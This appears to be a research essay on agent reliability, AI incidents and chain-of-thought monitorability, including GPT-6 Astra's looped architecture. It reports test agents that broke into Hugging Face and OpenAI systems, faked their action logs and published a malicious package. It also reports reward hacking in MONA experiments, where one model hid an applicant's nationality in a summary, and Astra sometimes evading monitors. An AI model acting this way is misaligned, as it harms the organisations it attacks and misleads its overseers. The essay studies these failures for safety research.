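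*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small model can complete a task of over a million steps if the program around it corrects errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The best reasoning models of 2025 could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks (31 and 63 moves), but almost always failed with more.

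The team's system, MAKER, makes a separate call for every move to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. Each prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the model can't fall into a pattern of repeating earlier mistakes it reads there.

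For each move, the program collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For an error rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Lead needed (k) | Errors per move after voting | Chance of 1,000 correct moves | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
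|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in a thousand | 37% | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system got every move right. This took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. If each call costs c and is right with probability p, the expected cost of a task with s moves is about c × s × k / (2p − 1), where k is the required lead. Since k needs to grow only logarithmically with s, doubling the number of moves little more than doubles the cost.

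By the same formulas, a model that got 10% of the moves wrong would need a lead of eight votes to have a better than 90% chance of finishing without an error. That is about ten calls per move instead of three. So a model with a hundred times the error rate would need only about three times as many calls, and each call might be cheaper. In the team's tests, small models made about as few errors per move as some more advanced reasoning models, and choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars over the other proprietary models.

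Splitting the task this finely is essential because the program checks whether answers match exactly. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two answers would rarely match completely, and by the team's formula the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Voting also depends on different calls making different mistakes. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both. Over the full million moves, though, a few were unusually hard for it, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program reduced shared errors by discarding badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

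### From a puzzle to open-ended work

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A short list of disk positions contains all the information needed for the next call. Each move has a single right answer, so the program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. That check would be less useful for software repairs, because two programmers who correctly fix the same fault rarely write identical code.

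Voting can even make things worse, because it favours the model's most common answer, which may be wrong on a hard decision. If a model makes the right choice 40% of the time and the same wrong choice the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes cuts its success rate to 23%. Using debate between calls instead brings other problems. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places the million-move result within a theory of error correction, but excludes general debate between models from that theory because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

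Someone also has to find a way to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues tried using some calls to propose ways to split a problem and others to vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but the researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough pieces.

Ought, the group that argued for supervising process instead of outcomes, explored this question with people before language models were good enough to use instead. In its experiments on "factored cognition", each person worked briefly on a small part of a problem without seeing the whole. In one version, programmers took turns on the same problem and knew only what their predecessors had written down, so any understanding left out of the notes was lost.

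Experiments with language models give mixed results. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, for a system that divides planning, reading the screen and acting among separate model calls. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment in which every way of dividing the work among agents lowered performance on PlanCraft, a planning test, by 39% to 70%. The paper's explanation is that the test is strictly sequential, so dividing the work only added coordination.

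The Towers of Hanoi is strictly sequential too, so sequential order alone can't be the obstacle. The amount of information that has to pass from one call to the next probably matters more. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a household task split between an explorer, which looks for objects, and an executor, which moves them. The explorer only has to report which object it found and where, so little information is lost. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that dividing a task offers little advantage when its parts depend closely on each other, and that adding agents doesn't reliably help.

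In everyday use, people still do much of the error correction. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Correcting errors becomes harder as tasks get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge agents' actions. On long runs, the models' ability to find the first mistake fell more sharply than their ability to rate single actions.

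Weakening each step therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what an agent can do. When a task divides cleanly into parts, the operator can make up for weaker steps with more calls. Weaker steps probably do reduce what the agent can achieve on other tasks, but nobody can work out by how much from the number of layers.

### Agents that broke into real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models wrote out their reasoning as they worked.

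The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other.

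Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one machine (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 secrets stored there.

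Anthropic reported four incidents in which each model worked alone. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It published a malicious package in a public software library, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which an outside tester's environment had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

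Nobody built these models to have weak steps, so none of this tests what a model with fewer layers would have done. But what the agents achieved clearly didn't come from any single step. The best released models can do about three minutes' worth of human work without writing, while these runs went on for hours or days. Wijk and colleagues also think the OpenAI agents reached several goals together that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Like amplification, this combined many limited calls into a stronger whole, but the agents organised it themselves, for a purpose that no person had approved.

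Changes outside the forward pass had a large effect on the same kind of behaviour. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product, a model compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often in some cases. Training matters as well. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. That comparison is less certain because the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

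### What the written reasoning was good for

Writing out their reasoning didn't stop the agents from attacking an outside company, even though one OpenAI agent wrote that doing so was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had not turned on its chain-of-thought monitors for these tests, so nobody was reading the agents' reasoning. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

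The record was essential for reconstructing the attack afterwards. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, together with the messages. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, considers reading the models' reasoning one of the only ways to find out what had happened. The log of actions was less reliable, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

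Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read everything. In six days they used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents that searched the material for them. The searching agents made errors that took some time to notice, and some also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were examining.

A readable record of a model's reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company based this on the models' reasoning, and later concluded that it had relied on that reasoning too heavily.

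The evidence came from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the run separately, without the history. These copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly acknowledged this for about 1% during the run. Anthropic then added signs that the internet was real to the transcript, at the point just before the model committed to its plan. With these signs, Mythos 5 wrote 88% of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

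This experiment is close to the text-editing test that supporters of written reasoning recommend, and the model's remarks about the simulation seem to have had little influence on its decision. But Anthropic found that a new chain-of-thought monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this behaviour.

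The model's own history had a strong effect. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the text, but only 40% of the time when three more turns followed. This resembles the way agents build on their own earlier mistakes. Starting each call with a short, fresh text, as MAKER does, might therefore help with judgement as well as accuracy, but the model would make each decision without seeing the larger plan.

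### Restricting tools, time and permissions

Some restrictions directly limit what an agent can do, and they work the same way however many layers the model has. The simplest is to cut off access. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's agents, however, got past their isolation by finding flaws in the software that enforced it, so this kind of limit depends on how secure that software is.

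A developer can also withhold particular tools. In the household task described above, the explorer can open cupboards and look around but can't move anything. The researchers chose this division to study performance, but it also means the explorer can't put anything in the wrong place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call limiting agents to low-risk actions a sensible precaution. They add that it works best where people understand the environment well enough to know which actions are dangerous, and where there are few ways to reach any given result. An agent with a general-purpose computer can usually reach the same result in many ways.

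Shorter runs leave less time for a plan to succeed. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, but it managed to do so only after about 1,400, so a cap of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before then. The cap would also end many legitimate projects.

Requiring human approval for every action is slow. Approving the 1,881 actions in that run at 30 seconds each would have taken almost 16 hours. Companies therefore use automatic checks to decide which actions to stop. Anthropic found that the checks in one of its products would have blocked two of the three incidents it examined in detail. Approving actions one at a time can also miss a harmful plan made up of actions that each look harmless.

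### Rewarding one action at a time

Farquhar and colleagues address such plans by changing what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions that maximise the current reward plus all later ones:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...,

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that achieves nothing now can therefore become attractive because it makes it easier to cheat later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on

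rᴵ + rᴬ.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through actions whose value the overseer can see in advance.

They compared the two kinds of training in three small environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It scored well in training and badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs.
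- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
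- **Pushing boxes.** On a simple grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

The loan experiment also shows a risk of relying on text. The summary was the only route from the application to the decision, and a monitor read all of it. The model still conveyed the nationality without using words the monitor flagged. It had to convey very little, since one bit is enough to choose between accepting and rejecting.

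MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision, and rewarded the summary according to the outcome, the hidden signals came back. The method also can't prevent cheating within a single action, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. MONA removes a reason to learn long deceptive plans, but a model might still follow plans it learned elsewhere in training.

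MONA probably also reduces performance somewhat. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, and it reports tests on language models only in tasks with two actions.

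The incentive MONA targets is real, however. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Applying MONA to such training would require an overseer to judge the actions of agents that work for days, including technical actions whose purpose is hard to see.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each action small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm with just one. A limit on depth does little to limit the harm one action can do, because an agent can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts. A harmful action can also be simple, such as a command of a few words that deletes a database.

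## GPT-6 Astra and the proposals to track computational depth

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. About two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the release, quotes the article's caution that less visible reasoning was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. The concern inside OpenAI and elsewhere was that developers might take the technique much further.

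### The reactions and OpenAI's reply

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He mainly feared that developers would next scale up the hidden part until a model reasons almost entirely in vectors. Several other experts also told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set.

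Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture.

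The reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true", but after the reply he was glad that the increase in depth seemed to be only minor. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike (2026) also found the reply reassuring and guessed from it that Astra has three or four loops.

OpenAI confirmed less than much of the coverage implied. Kahn wrote that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping, which would confirm that Astra loops. But Pachocki's public statement doesn't mention looping, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that he called the reporting confused without denying it. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops, but points out that a model with a greater number of ordinary layers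 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Astra loops some of its layers | The Information | One unnamed person; OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it in September |
| Astra has three or four loops | Arike | A guess from Pachocki's statement |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | A public statement without figures |
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI | Published test results |

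Kahn also wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. That is wrong for Astra, which still writes a chain of thought between its passes. OpenAI measured the length of this chain of thought and tested how well monitors could use it.

### What "within a factor of two" leaves open

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives Astra's depth only relative to an unknown number. If GPT-4's depth is 100 units, Astra's is between 50 and 200. Astra then at most doubled the depth of the models just before it if theirs was also 100, but may have tripled it if theirs was 67. Redwood Research considers a twofold or threefold increase possible because the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. At the rate Redwood projects for ordinary transformers, such an increase would take about three and a half to five and a half years.

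Greenblatt noted that the statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable loop count that OpenAI currently keeps low. In that case, OpenAI could deepen the model later with little effort. Whether this would work depends on how OpenAI trained it. Extra loops hurt Ouro but not Geiping and colleagues' model, which was trained with varying loop counts. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether a tiny amount of further training would make extra loops useful, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in a later model.

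The statement also doesn't specify whether the depth is for a single token or a whole response, which can differ in a looped model. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) suggests Astra may have the problem described earlier, in which a looped model's early loops can read what its late loops stored for previous tokens. OpenAI could rule this out by disclosing which stored results each loop can read.

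Some researchers doubt that a limit of this size achieves much. Geoffrey Irving has been asking experts in circuit complexity about such arguments. Arike reports that the experts agree so far that limiting a circuit's depth helps only if the limit is very low. Arike takes Irving to mean that a limit in the hundreds of layers is too loose. This objection would apply to many existing models as well as to Astra.

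### How much a monitor learns from Astra's reasoning

In Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a monitor, Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps that led to a solution, or judge whether Astra cheated on a programming task. In this group of tests, nobody asked Astra to hide anything from the monitor.

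The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. At the medium effort setting, the monitor scored lower on Astra in almost every test, largely because Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing.

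Most of the decline therefore comes from missing text. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. It remained in two others, one involving destructive actions and one that added a patient's opinion to a health question. The additions changed how Astra tended to answer, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, and more text doesn't help a monitor much if it leaves out the real influence.

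Wording accounted for a little of the difference. In programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment, but describes Astra's wording as somewhat less legible.

A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI discounts part of this gain. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. Some differences in other cases came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. The improvement was clearest in two tests where Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often.

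OpenAI's monitors read both the reasoning and the actions. The test monitor had access to both and still scored lower on Astra at most output lengths, so the better results from actions alone did not make up for the weaker reasoning record. OpenAI expects many highly destructive acts to be detectable from actions alone. Actions are much less useful for telling whether a model did badly on a safety experiment on purpose or because it lacked the ability.

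In separate tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but a model that behaved just as badly and wrote less about it could also receive fewer flags. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence of alignment relied on monitoring, which OpenAI also reported had become less reliable.

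### What Astra can do without writing

The system card reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated its no-CoT time horizon on maths at about 30 minutes, roughly ten times that of earlier models. The institute had little time for testing and warned that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data.

The *Think Fast* team, which had measured a horizon of about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, tested Astra on 37 of its benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The team's median projection in June had been just above 7 minutes by 2028.

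The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few difficult questions to show where its ability ends. The usual curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The team thought this implausible, so it added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. With other assumptions about the missing tasks, the median ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The older figure for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour.

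The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on imaginary tasks. These are the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly without written reasoning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups, each depending on the last | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
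| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups. Extra depth should help with such tasks, but so should better use of existing layers. Astra barely improved at Sudoku, which also requires long chains of deductions. On competition maths, adding 500 meaningless filler tokens raised its accuracy by another 12 percentage points, which again suggests that work was done in parallel.

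These results weaken the most encouraging trend among released models, which is that they do a growing share of long work in readable text. Astra's reported horizon as an agent, counted as a 40-hour week, is 60 to 160 times the team's estimate of its horizon without writing. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is 83. On these rough figures, the ratio did not grow as the earlier trends implied, because Astra's ability without writing kept pace with its ability as an agent.

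### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's staff attribute the decline mainly to greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, then at the company, wrote that it came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. The system card states more narrowly that OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in controllability, a model's ability to alter its written reasoning when asked. A model can become harder to monitor without becoming more controllable, for example by solving more problems without writing out its reasoning.

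Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why chain-of-thought monitoring was losing its value. OpenAI rewards the results of reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

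Pachocki gave three reasons why this is becoming harder to sustain. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

The last reason doesn't rule out a role for depth. Looping improves pretraining performance, so an architectural change could have contributed to the improvement Pachocki describes. His phrase "not contingent on architecture changes" may mean only that monitorability would have declined even without them.

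OpenAI's later research supports that reading. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, examines controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought (no-CoT ability) as imperfect proxies for monitorability. It finds that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve no-CoT ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. These findings are consistent with the system card's denial, which concerned only controllability. But they make it harder to maintain that architecture doesn't affect monitorability, because monitors have less to read when a model can do more without writing.

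Redwood Research thinks the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being "a significant contributing factor". A rough calculation makes this plausible. Arike cites an estimate from the *Think Fast* experiments with open models that the no-CoT horizon doubles when a model has 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about 6, from 3 minutes to 19, which is close to the estimate for Astra.

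The match is weaker evidence than it looks because open models with more layers usually also have more parameters and better training, so the estimate may overstate the effect of depth. Arike warns that the experiments had several such problems, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. It is also not known whether Astra's depth doubled.

Raschka has a more ordinary explanation for the shorter reasoning. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer words. He credits most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data. His account fits the finding that the gap in monitorability narrows at longer lengths, but it doesn't explain the tests in which the gap remained. Even if he is right, a supervisor still has less reasoning to read.

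*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to come from greater capability alone. It estimates that Astra's general ability would predict a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. OpenAI had also found in March that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, but Astra became more able to do so during that training. The possible causes the essay lists include looping, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and training data that now contains many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models. It adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong, because a decline caused purely by intelligence would be much harder to reverse than one caused by a design choice.

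### An experiment that could separate the causes

OpenAI improved Astra's pretraining, data and reinforcement learning, and probably its architecture, all in the same model, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop in monitorability. The case still shows that monitorability can fall substantially while depth stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a depth limit at that level would not have been enough to prevent the drop.

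A developer could separate the effects of depth from those of better training by building four models, two with ordinary layers and two with looped layers. In each pair, one model would get more pretraining. The developer would match the looped and ordinary designs as in the SMELT experiments. All four models would then go through the same reinforcement learning, since Astra's control over its reasoning grew at that stage.

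The comparison should be between looped and ordinary models of equal overall ability. If they are equally easy to monitor, depth matters only because it makes a model more capable. If the looped models are harder to monitor, looping itself makes monitoring harder, apart from its effect on capability. Repeating each run would show how much the results vary by chance. Running Astra with fewer loops wouldn't answer the question, just as stopping Ouro after one loop did not show what a shallow model can do.

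Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a less demanding check. A company would measure how much a new method raises an overall index of capability, both with and without written reasoning. Suppose that in the past, a ten-point gain overall came with a five-point gain without written reasoning. If a new architecture adds ten points overall and twelve without written reasoning, it has probably moved some reasoning out of the written text. The check can detect a disproportionate change but can't explain it, and it requires tests that the best models haven't mastered.

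### Would developers keep a limit?

Looping modestly reduces training compute, and Kahn describes lower running costs as attractive when business customers are complaining about their AI bills. Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it. That incentive is probably weak, because OpenAI, as Raschka notes, has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1 and so doesn't need a new architecture to do it.

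Looping also removes an obstacle that has kept ordinary transformers shallow. Adding layers to an ordinary model slows down all of its pretraining, and developers can't increase its depth afterwards. Arike points out that a developer could train a looped model with few loops and add more later, perhaps with a little further training. Arike sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than an ordinary one with the same maximum depth, but thinks someone is much more likely to build a very deep looped model than a very deep ordinary one.

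So far, larger looped models have not used more loops. According to a literature summary that Arike had an AI model write, loop counts at larger scale have fallen since Geiping and colleagues' model, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses only two. This suggests that companies currently have little reason to run hundreds of loops, but it is weak evidence about future models because no published test shows what more loops would do at Astra's scale.

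Some incentives favour readable reasoning. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the harm from a given amount of misalignment grows with a model's abilities. Pachocki also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing may hesitate to give them valuable work. But it suffers only part of the harm if something goes wrong, and a competitor that accepts less readable models may get ahead in the meantime.

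People within the companies also disagree about how much to invest in written reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it too brittle a foundation for long-term safety and opposed making its legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that its eventual failure is no reason to break it early when no replacement exists. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but the risk of gradually moving to many loops seemed "super bad" to him.

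### Reporting depth and checking the reports

Redwood Research's proposal has three parts. First, companies would regularly report how much their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in vectors, and outside evaluators would verify the reports. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the basic measure. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally.

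Evaluators could interview employees without needing to see the design, and employees would also have a way to tell them if the company's account was false. Tracking depth alone can miss some forms of hidden communication, so companies would ideally also disclose whether their agents exchange vectors, share memories stored as vectors, or read parts of each other's caches.

Second, companies would publish their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method substantially increases depth.

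Third, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design doesn't reduce monitorability, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly how much it invests in these architectures, for example as a share of its research staff and computing power.

Such reports would have answered several of the questions about Astra. OpenAI could have given Astra's depth as a multiple of an open model's instead of comparing it with a secret number. If the reports had also covered internal prototypes, they would have shown whether the company was already testing a version with many more loops.

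The six-month schedule may be too slow, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared on 17 November, only 75 days after the first Astra. A company that reported twice a year could release a new model and replace it between reports. Reporting on each new architecture would avoid this, provided the company applies the rule before deployment.

Reporting a model's computational depth doesn't limit it, and researchers disagree widely about where a limit should be. Arike cites a definition by Fabien Roger under which a system still relies mainly on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model of that depth could run 250 loops within that limit. Irving considers this limit far too permissive. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would let a model plan a reliable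 way to falsify the record of its actions, but thinks 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might.

Several people have called for companies to agree on a common standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead the work and said it would need careful technical specifications and political will. Korbak and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI wanted several companies to commit to avoiding unmonitorable designs. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for laws establishing independent audits of AI companies. He compared the argument over Astra to people disputing a company's finances on social media without audited accounts. Pachocki's essay also calls for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

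OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power, and said it had no plans to offer a setting that switches the model's reasoning off. Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In the system card, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit there, and neither promise sets a maximum depth.
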